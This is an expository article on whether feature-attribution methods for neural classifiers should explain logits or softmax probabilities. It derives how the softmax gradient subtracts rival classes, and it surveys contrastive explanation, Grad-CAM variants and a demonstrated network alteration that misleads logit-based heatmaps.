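# Explaining softmax probabilities or logits: what feature attributions show about competition between classes

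## Logits, softmax, attributions and contrastive questions

Feature attribution methods explain a machine-learning model's output on a particular input, such as a photograph or a sentence. They score each part of the input (a pixel, a word) by how much it contributed to some number the model computed. A classifier, which sorts inputs into labelled classes, first computes a raw score for every class, called the logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. Researchers have explained both logits and probabilities, often without discussing the choice, and the two explanations can differ for the same decision. Because the probabilities must sum to one, a class's probability can rise just because the logits of other classes fall, even if its own logit stays the same.

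### From logits to probabilities

Suppose a classifier reads a short biography and picks the person's occupation from a list of three. Its last layer produces a logit of 2 for dentist, 1 for surgeon and 0 for accountant. The softmax function turns these into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the total:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The three exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.665 for dentist, 0.245 for surgeon and 0.090 for accountant. Lowering the surgeon logit from 1 to −1 raises the probability of dentist to 0.844, even though the dentist and accountant logits stay the same.

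Adding the same amount to all three logits does not change the probabilities, so logits of 12, 11 and 10 give the same result as 2, 1 and 0. This property, called shift invariance, means that the softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The difference between two logits is the natural logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities. For example, the dentist logit exceeds the surgeon logit by 1, which is the natural logarithm of 0.665 / 0.245 ≈ 2.72. The log-odds of dentist, log(p / (1 − p)), compare it with both other classes together and are 0.69 here.

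Classifiers usually learn by minimising the cross-entropy loss. When each training example has a single correct class t, the loss is −log p_t. The loss is 0.41 if the biography belongs to a dentist and 2.41 if it belongs to an accountant, a class to which the model gave a probability of only 0.090. The logits enter this loss only through the softmax. For this reason, Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, regard the probabilities as the network's intended output and the logits as an intermediate step. Programming libraries offer a version of the loss that accepts logits, but it applies the softmax internally, so training still targets probabilities.

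### Attribution methods

Attribution is easy in a linear model. If z = w_1 x_1 + ... + w_n x_n + b, then feature i contributes w_i x_i, and the contributions plus the constant b add up to the score z. Deep networks have no such ready-made breakdown, and the methods below construct one in different ways.

The gradient is the oldest of the common methods for deep image classifiers. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed the derivative of a class score with respect to every pixel and drew the absolute values as a "saliency map". A small change to a bright pixel would move the score a lot. Input times gradient multiplies each derivative by the feature's value. Unlike the saliency map, the result is signed, and for a linear model it equals w_i x_i.

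Both describe the model only in the immediate neighbourhood of the input. Where the output has flattened out, the derivative is close to zero even for a feature that did much to bring the output there. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed Integrated Gradients as a remedy. The user picks a baseline x′ that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image, and the method averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

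IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i dα

The resulting scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points on the line approximates the integral well enough.

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced a method for convolutional image networks that attributes a class score to locations in the last convolutional layer rather than to individual pixels. Each channel in that layer is a coarse grid recording where in the image some learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over each channel's grid, uses the averages as weights to add the channels together, and sets negative values in the sum to zero. The result is a blurry heatmap, 14 by 14 cells for the VGG network.

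Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output score and moves it backwards one layer at a time. *Robust Explainability* (Nielsen, Dera and colleagues, 2021) describes the rule as dividing each neuron's share among the neurons below it in proportion to their contributions to its activation, so that the total stays roughly constant. DeepLIFT, presented in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017), also works backwards through the layers, but it distributes the difference between the output on the actual input and the output on a reference input.

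Perturbation methods remove or alter part of the input and record the change in the output, so they need no gradients. The crudest version slides a grey patch over an image. In *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks*, Zintgraf, Cohen and Welling (2016) instead replaced each patch with samples of pixel values that were likely given the surrounding pixels, and averaged the predictions. Shapley values, which come from the theory of cost sharing, are computed by switching the features from their baseline values to their real ones one at a time and averaging each feature's effect over every possible order. With n features there are n! orders, so practical tools have to approximate.

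### The explained quantity as a separate choice

None of these recipes specifies which number to explain. Nielsen and colleagues write S_c for the score of class c, which they say can be either a logit or a softmax probability, and give the same formulas for both. Here, "explained quantity" means the number that an attribution divides among the features. It may be a logit, a probability, the logarithm of a probability or the difference between two logits, so reporting only that Integrated Gradients was used does not identify the explained quantity.

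The papers that introduced feature attribution methods disagree about whether to explain logits or probabilities. Simonyan and colleagues used logits, but the reason they gave was for another technique in the same paper, which synthesises an image that maximises a class's score. An optimiser can raise a class's probability by lowering the scores of other classes, and they wanted it to concentrate on the class in question. They also tried maximising the probability and found the images less striking. Selvaraju and colleagues also defined Grad-CAM on the score "before the softmax", but for image captions they took the gradient of the caption's log probability. Shrikumar and colleagues are unusual in treating the choice as one that needs an argument. They preferred logits because a probability near 1 distorts comparisons between inputs, but they saw that logits leave out the softmax's normalisation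 over classes. To correct for this, they subtracted from each feature's contribution its average contribution to all classes.

Sundararajan and colleagues instead used Integrated Gradients to explain probabilities. They defined the function to explain as one with values between 0 and 1, printed softmax scores beside their example images, and attributed the probability of each output word in a translation system to the words of the source sentence. Zintgraf and colleagues worked with the log-odds of the probability, and are among the few who compared explanations before and after the softmax. For one photograph of an elephant, the three highest-scoring classes were all kinds of elephant. Maps computed before the softmax looked much the same for all three, since the same features count towards each. Maps computed on the softmax output differed, and highlighted the ears as the feature that distinguished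 the classes. Zintgraf and colleagues showed only a handful of pictures and did not count how often this happens, but the example shows that the choice of output can change the map even when the method and the network stay fixed.

Software also makes this division less clear. Wang and Wang (2022) observed in *Why Not Other Classes?* that classification models written in PyTorch, a widely used deep-learning library, usually end at the logits. Applying Integrated Gradients to such a model therefore explains a logit, although the method's inventors presented it for probabilities. Wang and Wang found this in two popular toolkits of the time, Captum and TorchRay. Lerma and Lucas found the opposite substitution in some implementations of Grad-CAM, which use softmax scores instead of the logits in the original definition.

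Lerma and Lucas go further and hold that Integrated Gradients cannot use logits without losing its independence from how a network is built. Attributions of a logit still add up correctly, because the completeness theorem covers any real-valued function that is differentiable almost everywhere. But two networks can return identical probabilities on every input and yet have different logits, and then their attributions may differ too. Whether that is a defect depends on whether one takes the network's behaviour to be its logits or its probabilities.

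### Fact, foil and difference

The choice of number matters partly because people who ask for an explanation want different things. The philosopher Peter Lipton argued in 1990 that many requests for explanation have the form "why P rather than Q?", where P, the fact, is what happened and Q, the foil, is an alternative that did not. The causes of any event go back indefinitely, and the foil helps to select among them. Under Lipton's difference condition, a good answer cites a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of Q's failure to occur. A cause present on both sides may be real, but it does not explain the contrast.

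Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, use a hiring decision to show that the right explanation of a fact depends on the alternative it is contrasted with. When the question is why a firm hired a candidate rather than nobody, the answer leaves out her application, because although it was one of the causes of the hiring, it could equally have led to a rejection. When the question is why the firm hired her rather than a second candidate, the answer also leaves out her college degree if both candidates have one.

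Tim Miller, a computer scientist, brought this line of thought into AI with a 2019 survey of research on explanation in philosophy and the social sciences. He argued that people's why-questions are typically contrastive, often with an unstated foil, and that designers of AI explanations should build on this. Jacovi and colleagues therefore warn that people who receive an explanation with no stated foil tend to supply their own, which may not be the one the explanation fits.

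Lipton's condition compares two histories, but a classifier runs one computation on one input, so the condition needs a small adaptation. The nearest equivalent of a cause that makes a difference is a feature that contributes unequally to the logits of the fact and the foil. Writers also differ in what they use as the foil. Wang and Wang cite both Lipton and Miller for the claim that people who ask about a classification implicitly mean "why class t, but not others?", which contrasts the fact with all the alternatives at once. Jacovi and colleagues cite the same two authors but allow a single class as the foil. These two contrasts require different calculations.

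### Three questions about one prediction

To illustrate the differences, suppose the biography classifier is linear and only three words of the text matter. The table below shows their invented contributions, which add up to the earlier logits of 2, 1 and 0. The last column shows how much deleting each word lowers the probability of dentist from 0.665.

| Word | Dentist logit | Surgeon logit | Accountant logit | Dentist minus surgeon | Dentist minus accountant | Fall in probability of dentist |
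|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "experience" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Dr." | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.16 |
| "Oral" | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.22 |

"Why dentist?" is a question about the dentist logit if it means what the model found in the text in favour of that class. The word "experience" contributes most, supplying half of the score. But it raises all three logits equally, so deleting it leaves every probability unchanged. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), an earlier account of DeepLIFT, likewise notes that any unit that feeds all the classes with equal weight has an effective contribution of zero to the softmax output.

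The question "Why dentist and not the others?" concerns the probability, or equally the log-odds. "Experience" disappears from the answer, and "Oral" comes first, ahead of "Dr." The two words tie at 1.5 if one adds up each word's two contrasts, but "Oral" has the larger effect on the probability because it separates dentist from surgeon, the closer rival. "Dr." only separates dentist from accountant, which was far behind anyway. The gradient of the softmax also gives more weight to strong rivals.

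The question "Why dentist rather than surgeon?" names surgeon as the foil, so the quantity to explain is the difference between the two classes' logits, a pairwise contrast. "Oral" accounts for this entire difference, and "Dr." contributes nothing. If the foil is accountant instead, "Dr." becomes the main reason. An attribution of the probability would mislead someone asking either question, because it mixes the two comparisons in proportions they did not choose.

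With only two classes, much of this confusion goes away, because "not the others" and "rather than that one" mean the same thing. Many two-class models have a single output y, which the sigmoid function 1 / (1 + exp(−y)) turns into the probability of the positive class. This logit equals the log-odds, so explaining it explains a comparison between the two classes. Wang and Wang show that in a linear two-class model with a softmax, the comparison depends on the difference between the two weight vectors, and neither vector is enough by itself. Habits formed on two-class models therefore do not apply to a model with a thousand classes, because a single logit there does not compare its class with any other.

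### Faithfulness and plausibility

An attribution can be judged by its faithfulness, which is how well it matches what the model relies on, or by its plausibility, which is how sensible it looks to a person. The two differ when a model relies on something unexpected. For example, Wang and Wang note that a network given a bird photograph with a person in one corner may have relied on the person. If it did, a heatmap highlighting only the bird would be plausible but unfaithful.

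Plausibility is easy to check by eye, but testing faithfulness requires choosing which output to measure, such as a logit or a probability. Selvaraju and colleagues masked patches of 2,510 images, measured how much the network's score changed, and compared the result with the heatmaps. The rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for Guided Backpropagation, an older gradient method. Grad-CAM improved on a low baseline, but the result applies only to the score they measured, because an attribution could track a logit perfectly and still do badly in the same test run on probabilities.

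In the same paper, Selvaraju and colleagues imperceptibly altered a photograph of a boxer dog and a tiger cat until the VGG-16 network assigned a probability above 0.9999 to "airliner" and about 10⁻²⁰ to "boxer". The Grad-CAM maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still highlighted the dog and the cat. The researchers count this as robustness, and the maps may well be faithful to the two logits they explain. But the maps don't explain why the network answered "airliner" rather than "boxer".

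## How the softmax gradient subtracts the rivals

The Grad-CAM maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" each explained a single logit, so neither depended on the logit of the winning class, "airliner". A map of the probability of "boxer" would depend on it, because the softmax divides each class's exponential by the sum of all the classes' exponentials. The gradient of a class's probability is exactly a positive number times the difference between the gradient of its logit and a weighted average of the rivals' logit gradients.

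### The derivation

Consider first how the target's probability p_t responds to the logits themselves. Raising the target's logit z_t increases both the numerator exp(z_t) and the total in the denominator, and the quotient rule gives

∂p_t / ∂z_t = p_t − p_t² = p_t (1 − p_t)

Raising a rival's logit z_s increases only the denominator, so this derivative is negative:

∂p_t / ∂z_s = −p_t p_s

An input feature affects the probability only through the logits. The chain rule therefore adds up its effects along every route, one route per class. With ∇ standing for the list of derivatives with respect to all the features, this gives

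∇p_t = p_t (1 − p_t) ∇z_t − Σ_{s≠t} p_t p_s ∇z_s

Taking the factor p_t (1 − p_t) outside leaves each rival's gradient with the weight a_s = p_s / (1 − p_t):

∇p_t = p_t (1 − p_t) [∇z_t − Σ_{s≠t} a_s ∇z_s]

The rivals' probabilities add up to 1 − p_t, so the weights add up to 1 and the bracket, which is the weighted contrast, subtracts a weighted average. Wang and Wang define the same weights as a softmax over the rivals' logits alone. A rival whose logit is one point higher than another's gets e ≈ 2.72 times the weight.

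The derivation holds for any logits that are differentiable functions of the features, not only linear ones. The features can be pixels or the activations of a hidden layer.

*ECSEL* (2026), which introduces a classifier whose scores are sums of products of powers of the features, arrives at a different arrangement of the same result. There the average runs over all the classes, including the target:

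∇p_t = p_t [∇z_t − Σ_k p_k ∇z_k]

The two versions agree because the target's own term in the average cancels a fraction p_t of the target's gradient, leaving 1 − p_t. The form with the average makes it easier to see that a feature raises a class's probability only if it raises that class's logit by more than the probability-weighted average over all classes.

### A biography with a shared word

Suppose a linear classifier labels a biography as nurse, surgeon or dentist based on four words. Each word is a feature with the value 1 when present, so its contribution to a logit equals the logit's gradient with respect to that feature. The numbers in this example are invented.

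| Word | Nurse logit | Surgeon logit | Dentist logit | Weighted contrast for nurse | Gradient of nurse probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "clinic" | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| "ward" | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.488 |
| "operation" | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "teeth" | 0 | 0 | 2 | −1 | −0.244 |

The logits are 6 for nurse and 5 for each of its two rivals, which the softmax turns into probabilities of about 0.576, 0.212 and 0.212. The rivals have equal probabilities, so each has a weight of one half. For "teeth", the weighted contrast is 0 − (½ × 0 + ½ × 2) = −1. Multiplying each weighted contrast by 0.576 × 0.424 ≈ 0.244 gives the last column.

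"Clinic" ranks first in the explanation of the nurse logit, where it supplies half the score, but falls to zero in the explanation of the probability, for the same reason as "experience" in the earlier biography. "Teeth" has no effect on the nurse logit, so its attribution there is zero, but it lowers the probability of nurse by supporting dentist. "Operation" also falls to zero in the explanation of the probability, because the one point it adds to the nurse logit equals the average of what it adds to the rivals' logits.

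The weights depend on the whole text, even though the model is linear. If the biography did not contain "teeth", the logits would be 6, 5 and 3, and surgeon would carry 0.88 of the weight instead of half. The contrast for "operation" would then fall from 0 to about −0.76, but the word's attribution for each logit would stay the same, because each word's contribution to a logit is fixed in a linear model.

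The identity is exact for gradients but only approximate for methods that delete features and measure the change. A gradient is the rate of change at one point, while deleting a word is a large step, during which the weights and the factor in front of the bracket both shift. The gradient for "ward" is 0.488, but deleting the word lowers the probability of nurse by 0.421, from 0.576 to 0.155.

### Probability, log-probability and log-odds

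Some researchers explain the logarithm of the probability instead, or the log-odds. Neither brings in a new comparison between classes. The derivative of log p_t is ∇p_t / p_t, so one factor cancels:

∇ log p_t = (1 − p_t) [∇z_t − Σ_{s≠t} a_s ∇z_s]

For the log-odds, the softmax total cancels from the ratio p_t / (1 − p_t), which leaves exp(z_t) divided by the sum of the rivals' exponentials. Hence

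log(p_t / (1 − p_t)) = z_t − log Σ_{s≠t} exp(z_s)

The gradient of the last term is the weighted average Σ a_s ∇z_s, so the gradient of the log-odds equals the expression in brackets, with no factor in front.

| Explained quantity | Factor | Factor for nurse | "clinic" | "ward" | "operation" | "teeth" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | p_t (1 − p_t) | 0.244 | 0 | 0.488 | 0 | −0.244 |
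| Log-probability | 1 − p_t | 0.424 | 0 | 0.848 | 0 | −0.424 |
| Log-odds | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | −1 |

All three factors are positive, so at a single input the features have the same order and signs in all three gradients. A heatmap rescaled to its own maximum will therefore look the same for all three. This explains why Lerma and Lucas, in preliminary tests, saw no noticeable difference, with few exceptions, when they replaced the probability with its logarithm in Grad-CAM. The replacement did make a difference in one example for RSI Grad-CAM, which combines gradients from a sequence of inputs, because the factor changes along that sequence.

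The factors matter when comparing attributions between inputs. In a second biography, "ward" might again have a weighted contrast of 2, but with the model giving nurse a probability of 0.99. The gradient of the probability would then be 0.02 instead of 0.488, while the gradient of the log-odds would still be 2. Ranking words across many biographies by their probability gradients would therefore favour words from biographies the model was unsure about.

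Etmann, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) met this problem in *Deep Relevance Regularization*, where they trained a network to distinguish breast from ovarian tumours by their mass spectra. To make the network rely on few parts of each spectrum, they added a penalty on the size of its attributions to the training loss. With attributions of the probability, the penalty would have fallen hardest on samples near 50 per cent and hardly touched those the network classified with high confidence. They wanted the reverse, because a network can tolerate a restriction on samples it already classifies well, so they advised using logits. The log-odds would also have removed the unwanted factor, while keeping the comparison between the two tumour types.

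The same weighted contrast appears in training. When t is the correct class, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is this contrast multiplied by −(1 − p_t). As Lerma and Lucas point out, the gradient of one logit therefore does not capture a feature's effect on the loss, while the gradient of the correct class's probability captures it without requiring any other output. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) computes attributions for the negative log-probability to match a theory of training dynamics, and describes logit gradients as the more common choice. Because the log-probability is negated, a positive attribution marks a feature that counts against the class.

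The factor 1 − p also appears in work that attributes a model's output to its training examples, where the derivatives are taken with respect to the model's parameters. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) compares cross-entropy with the negative log-odds for language models. The cross-entropy gradient shrinks with 1 − p as the model becomes confident of a token. The derivatives of the negative log-odds with respect to the logits are −1 for the correct token and a_s for each other token s, so the vector they form always has a length between 1 and √2. The gradient earlier in the network can still be small, because the effects on different logits can cancel, as they do for "Clinic", which has a contrast of zero under every scaling.

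The log-odds can also be written as a comparison with the rivals one by one. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a review of attribution methods, rearranges it as a soft minimum of the target's leads z_t − z_s:

log(p_t / (1 − p_t)) = −log Σ_{s≠t} exp(−(z_t − z_s))

If one rival is much closer than the others, the soft minimum is nearly the lead over that rival. In the biography both leads are 1, and the soft minimum is 1 − log 2 ≈ 0.31, less than either lead, because two equally close rivals lower the target's odds more than one does. The review illustrates the effect with a photograph of a passenger car and a locomotive. An LRP map of the "passenger car" logit gives positive scores to both vehicles. In the map of the log-odds, the locomotive's scores become negative because it supports the class "locomotive". This is only one picture, but it shows the pattern expected from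 the bracket when a feature helps the target and helps a strong rival more.

*DiffGradCAM* (2025) applies Grad-CAM to the target's logit minus a summary of the rivals' logits. The summary can be their mean, their maximum or the log of their summed exponentials. Subtracting the log of the summed exponentials gives the target's log-odds, so this version computes the weighted contrast exactly. The mean gives all rivals equal weight, and the maximum gives all the weight to the strongest.

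### Wang and Wang's propositions

In 2022, Wang and Wang proposed the weighted contrast as a general way to convert existing methods, and supported it with three propositions. Proposition 1 makes the earlier point about two-class models precise. Under training by gradient descent, the single weight vector w of a linear sigmoid model is equivalent to the difference w_1 − w_2 in a softmax model. They take this as a reason to expect larger models to compare classes too.

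Under Proposition 2, the identity derived above, weighted contrastive explanations of the logits are "equivalent" to explanations of the softmax probabilities in gradient methods. "Equivalent" here means proportional, with p_t (1 − p_t) as the constant, so at any one input both give the same feature ranking and the same heatmap up to scale.

By Proposition 3, if the rule that carries an explanation backwards through a network's layers is linear, subtracting the rivals at the output and propagating the result gives the same explanation as propagating each class's explanation separately and subtracting at any later step. It therefore makes sense for Wang and Wang to start from the final layer, where a deep classifier is a linear model on features that all the classes share. Propagating back from a single logit uses only that class's weights in this layer.

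Back-propagating from the probability gives the same map as the weighted contrast but needs only one backward pass. Computing the weighted contrast from its definition takes a separate pass for each class, or 1,000 passes for a model with 1,000 classes. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of “Why Not Other Classes?”*, report that they missed this when they first read the paper because it presented the weighted contrast as a new method. They also note that researchers were already back-propagating from probabilities before 2022. They see the paper's contribution as explaining what that practice computes, and the algebra supports this view. Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida (2019), in *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, had already used the derivatives p_t (1 − p_t) and −p_t p_s as the starting values for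 LRP.

Ordinary layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the target's logit and gives every other class zero. *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) introduced a contrastive version that subtracts a second relevance map so that the parts common to both cancel. In the form that Iwana and colleagues compare with their own method, every rival starts with the same negative value, and the starting values of all the classes sum to zero. If the target is "zebra" and the photograph shows a zebra beside an elephant, this form would subtract as much for each class absent from the picture as for "elephant". The softmax derivatives also sum to zero, but they put most of the subtraction on the rivals to which the network assigns high probabilities.

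The result is close to Wang and Wang's weighted contrast but not identical. Ordinary LRP scales each class's map by that class's logit, while the softmax version starts each class from a derivative. The softmax version therefore subtracts maps that all begin from one unit of relevance, so two rivals with the same probability count equally.

### Cai's theorem for Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM returns a heatmap rather than a gradient, so the identity needs an extra step. Grad-CAM averages the gradients, multiplies the channels from the forward pass by those averages, and adds the results. The channels are the same whichever class one explains, so the heatmap is linear in the gradients. A weighted difference of gradients therefore produces the same weighted difference of heatmaps.

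Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, states this as a theorem. Let E_k be the Grad-CAM heatmap for the logit of class k, before the final step that sets negative values to zero. The heatmap for the probability of class c is then

E_c(probability) = p_c Σ_{k≠c} p_k (E_c − E_k)

Because the rivals' probabilities add up to 1 − p_c, this equals p_c (1 − p_c) times the weighted contrast of the heatmaps. The values for "ward" are consistent with this: 0.576 × [0.212 × (2 − 0) + 0.212 × (2 − 0)] ≈ 0.488. The middle lines of Cai's proof swap the two terms of the difference, which would give −0.488, but the final formula is right.

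Written like this, the probability heatmap is a sum of pairwise contrasts, one against each rival. If the heatmap for "tiger cat" also covers the boxer dog next to it, subtracting the heatmap for "boxer" removes the dog. *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* (2026) keeps these contrasts separate with ContrastiveCAMs, maps that each explain why a model favours one class over a single competitor. It builds them on HiResCAM, a method related to Grad-CAM that multiplies each activation by its own gradient instead of the gradient's channel average. Cai's theorem also covers HiResCAM, because the method is still linear without the averaging.

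### Where a ReLU or an absolute value breaks the identity

The identity carries over to any method that is linear in the gradient, such as input times gradient or blurring a gradient map with a fixed filter. Eriksson and colleagues proved the same proportionality for XGradCAM, which averages the gradients with weights taken from the activations. Their version uses absolute values of the activations in these weights, but it is still linear in the gradient because the activations do not depend on the class. Integrated Gradients is linear in the gradient at each point of its path, but the weights a_s and the factor change along it.

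Many methods include a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and applying it before the subtraction can hide a word's effect. Suppose the biography also contains the word "engine", which contributes −1 to nurse and −3 to each of the other two occupations. It counts against all three, but least against nurse, so its weighted contrast is −1 − (−3) = 2 and it raises the probability of nurse. If a ReLU is applied to each class's attributions first, all three values become zero and "engine" disappears. With absolute values, the subtraction gives 1 − 3 = −2, and the word appears to count against nurse.

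Whether this happens depends on the order of the steps. Standard Grad-CAM applies its ReLU once, at the end. When run on a probability, it first forms the weighted contrast and then deletes the negative part, so "ward" would remain and "teeth" would be removed. The result is correct but incomplete. Subtracting finished Grad-CAM maps for several logits gives a different result, because each map has already lost its negative values. Rescaling each map to its own maximum, as software usually does for display, also distorts the subtraction because it changes the maps' relative magnitudes.

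LayerCAM, another relative of Grad-CAM, applies a ReLU to the gradients before multiplying them by the activations, so Cai's theorem does not extend to it. FullGrad, which combines gradients from all layers of the network, takes absolute values. Eriksson and colleagues had to remove the absolute values to get a contrastive version, a change they admit "heavily alters the method". The resulting maps were entirely negative and looked contrastive only after normalisation.

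They also removed the ReLUs from gradient-weighted attention rollout, a method for vision transformers, and ran it from the probability. Removing the ReLUs is not enough to restore the identity here, because the method multiplies matrices from successive layers, each of which already contains a gradient, and a product of gradients is not linear. The resulting maps are therefore not the weighted contrast of the logit maps. They may still be useful, and the researchers found them more detailed for two closely matched dishes.

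A ReLU disrupts the agreement between probability, log-probability and log-odds less, because multiplying by a positive number before a ReLU or an absolute value has the same effect as multiplying afterwards. LayerCAM therefore gives the same map, up to scale, for all three quantities at a given input, although none of these maps is a weighted contrast of LayerCAM's logit maps.

### Gradients that sum to zero

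The probabilities of all the classes add up to 1 whatever the input. Differentiating both sides of that equation gives

Σ_k ∇p_k = 0

For every feature, then, the gradients of the class probabilities sum to zero. The biography example shows how each word moves probability from one class to another.

| Word | Nurse probability | Surgeon probability | Dentist probability | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
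| "clinic" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "ward" | 0.488 | −0.244 | −0.244 | 0 |
| "operation" | 0 | 0.212 | −0.212 | 0 |
| "teeth" | −0.244 | −0.090 | 0.334 | 0 |

Logit attributions have no such constraint, and those of "clinic" add up to 9. No feature can raise the probability of every class at once. *ECSEL* states that raising one class's probability necessarily lowers others. At least one other class's probability must fall, but not all of them do. For example, "operation" leaves the probability of nurse unchanged.

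The zero for a shared word and the zero sum across classes both follow from the matrix of derivatives ∂p_k / ∂z_j, which has one row and one column per class. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* gives this matrix as diag(p) − pp^⊤. Each row sums to zero, so a feature that moves every logit equally has no effect on any probability. The matrix is symmetric, so each column also sums to zero, and the other classes lose whatever probability one class gains.

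With two classes, the gradients of the two probabilities are exact opposites, which Etmann and colleagues write as ∇p_1 = p_1 (1 − p_1)(∇z_1 − ∇z_2) and ∇p_2 = −∇p_1. The map for the second class is the first map with its signs reversed and contains no further information. Nearly the same thing happens in models with more classes when two of them hold almost all the probability. Eriksson and colleagues saw almost complementary heatmaps for the top two species in bird photographs where this was the case. The softmax would produce this mirroring whatever the network had learned, so the second map does not confirm the first.

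The gradients of the log-probabilities sum to zero only after each is multiplied by its class's probability, which turns it back into the gradient of that probability. Without this weighting, the gradients for "ward" are 0.848, −1.152 and −1.152, which add up to about −1.46. The log-odds gradients sum to zero only when there are two classes. With three or more classes, therefore, only maps of the probabilities themselves can be read as a transfer from some classes to others.

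## What a single logit leaves undetermined

Adding the same function g(x) to every logit z_k(x) leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, because exp(g(x)) multiplies both the numerator and the denominator. If g is constant, the logit gradients don't change either, but otherwise each gradient changes from ∇z_k to ∇z_k + ∇g. Two classifiers can therefore give the same probabilities on every input and still have different attributions for every logit.

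### Adding 5 to the weights of a shared word

In the classifier of nurses, surgeons and dentists, the word "clinic" had a weight of 3 for each occupation. Adding 5 to all three weights raises all three logits by 5 in biographies that contain the word and leaves the logits of other biographies unchanged, so no probability changes. The table compares this with adding 5 to the three weights of "teeth" instead.

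| Word | Nurse logit, original | Nurse logit, 5 added to "clinic" | Nurse logit, 5 added to "teeth" | Gradient of nurse probability, all versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "clinic" | 3 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| "ward" | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.488 |
| "operation" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "teeth" | 0 | 0 | 5 | −0.244 |

Adding 5 to "clinic" raises its share of the nurse logit from 3 points out of 6 to 8 out of 11. Adding 5 to "teeth" makes it the strongest support for nurse, although "teeth" lowers the probability of nurse in every version. A suitable g can move any word to the top of the list or give its attribution either sign.

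Methods that don't use gradients have the same problem. Deleting "clinic" lowers the nurse logit by 3 in the original classifier and by 8 in the altered one. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values are also affected, because each feature's attribution in the altered classifier is its attribution for the original logit plus its attribution for g.

The shift g cancels in any difference between logits, so it does not affect the pairwise contrast, the log-odds or the weighted contrast, whose weights on the rivals add up to 1. Wang and Wang apply the same shift to a linear model as a sanity check on attributions. It changes the score w_t x for a single class but not the target's score minus the plain average of its rivals' scores.

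### Logit gradients and the density of images

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, concluded from shift invariance that individual logits and their gradients are "meaningless on their own". They then had to explain why the gradient maps of ordinary networks so often resemble the object in the picture, even though logit gradients can take any form without affecting classification.

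Their proposed answer treats the logits as describing the data as well as the labels. One can read exp(z_k(x)) as an unnormalised probability density for image x occurring with label k. Dividing by the sum over all labels gives back the softmax, so this reading is consistent with the classifier's predictions. If all classes are equally common, the gradient of z_k is then the gradient of the log density of images within class k, and it points towards changes that would make the image more typical of class k.

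Under this reading, summing exp(z_k(x)) over the classes gives an implied density of images regardless of label, and adding g(x) to every logit multiplies that density by exp(g(x)). So the part of the logits that classification leaves undetermined corresponds to how common the model implies each image is.

Srinivas and Fleuret hypothesised that maps look sensible when this implied density is close to the real one. They trained four versions of an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The first was a standard network. The second was trained with an extra term, called score matching, that moves the implied density closer to that of the data, and the third with a term that moves it further away. The fourth was trained with a penalty on the size of its logit gradients. For each network, they replaced the pixels that had the smallest gradients with the image's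 mean pixel value and measured how much accuracy remained.

The score-matched network and the one with the gradient penalty did best in this test, and the network pushed away from the data did worst. The top two could have done better partly because they tolerated missing pixels better, so Srinivas and Fleuret also used each network's gradients to choose pixels but always measured the accuracy of the standard network. The gradients of the score-matched and gradient-penalised networks were better than the standard network's own gradients at identifying the pixels it could do without.

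That complicates reading a logit gradient as an account of one particular network, and it fits the idea that these gradients partly describe the data. But the experiment did not isolate the shift, because the extra terms also changed the classifiers. Accuracy was 78.0 per cent for the standard network, 72.2 for the score-matched one and 74.9 for the one pushed away from the data. The least accurate network had some of the best gradients, so the quality of a logit map is a poor guide to the quality of the classifier.

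Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using logit gradients and recommend that pixel-deletion tests measure the change in probability or accuracy rather than in a logit. They also show that gradients of the loss, and by extension of the probability, are not entirely reliable. Adding a sine wave of height 0.001 and frequency 10,000 to the loss would barely alter its value but could change its slope by up to 10. The gradient would still correctly describe the loss, which would now be slightly jagged. Shifting the logits, by contrast, changes their gradients without changing the probabilities at all.

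### A network altered to mislead Grad-CAM

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, built such a shift into a real network. They took VGG19, an image classifier trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, and added the same term to all of its logits:

t = 10 Σ_k A_00k

Here A_00k is the activation in the top left cell of channel k in the last pooling layer. The alteration did not change the class probabilities. In the original network, the Grad-CAM map for "soccer ball" highlighted the ball. In the altered network, the map of the logit highlighted the upper left corner of the picture. The same happened for the class "maze" and in a photograph of a dog. The maps of the probabilities did not change.

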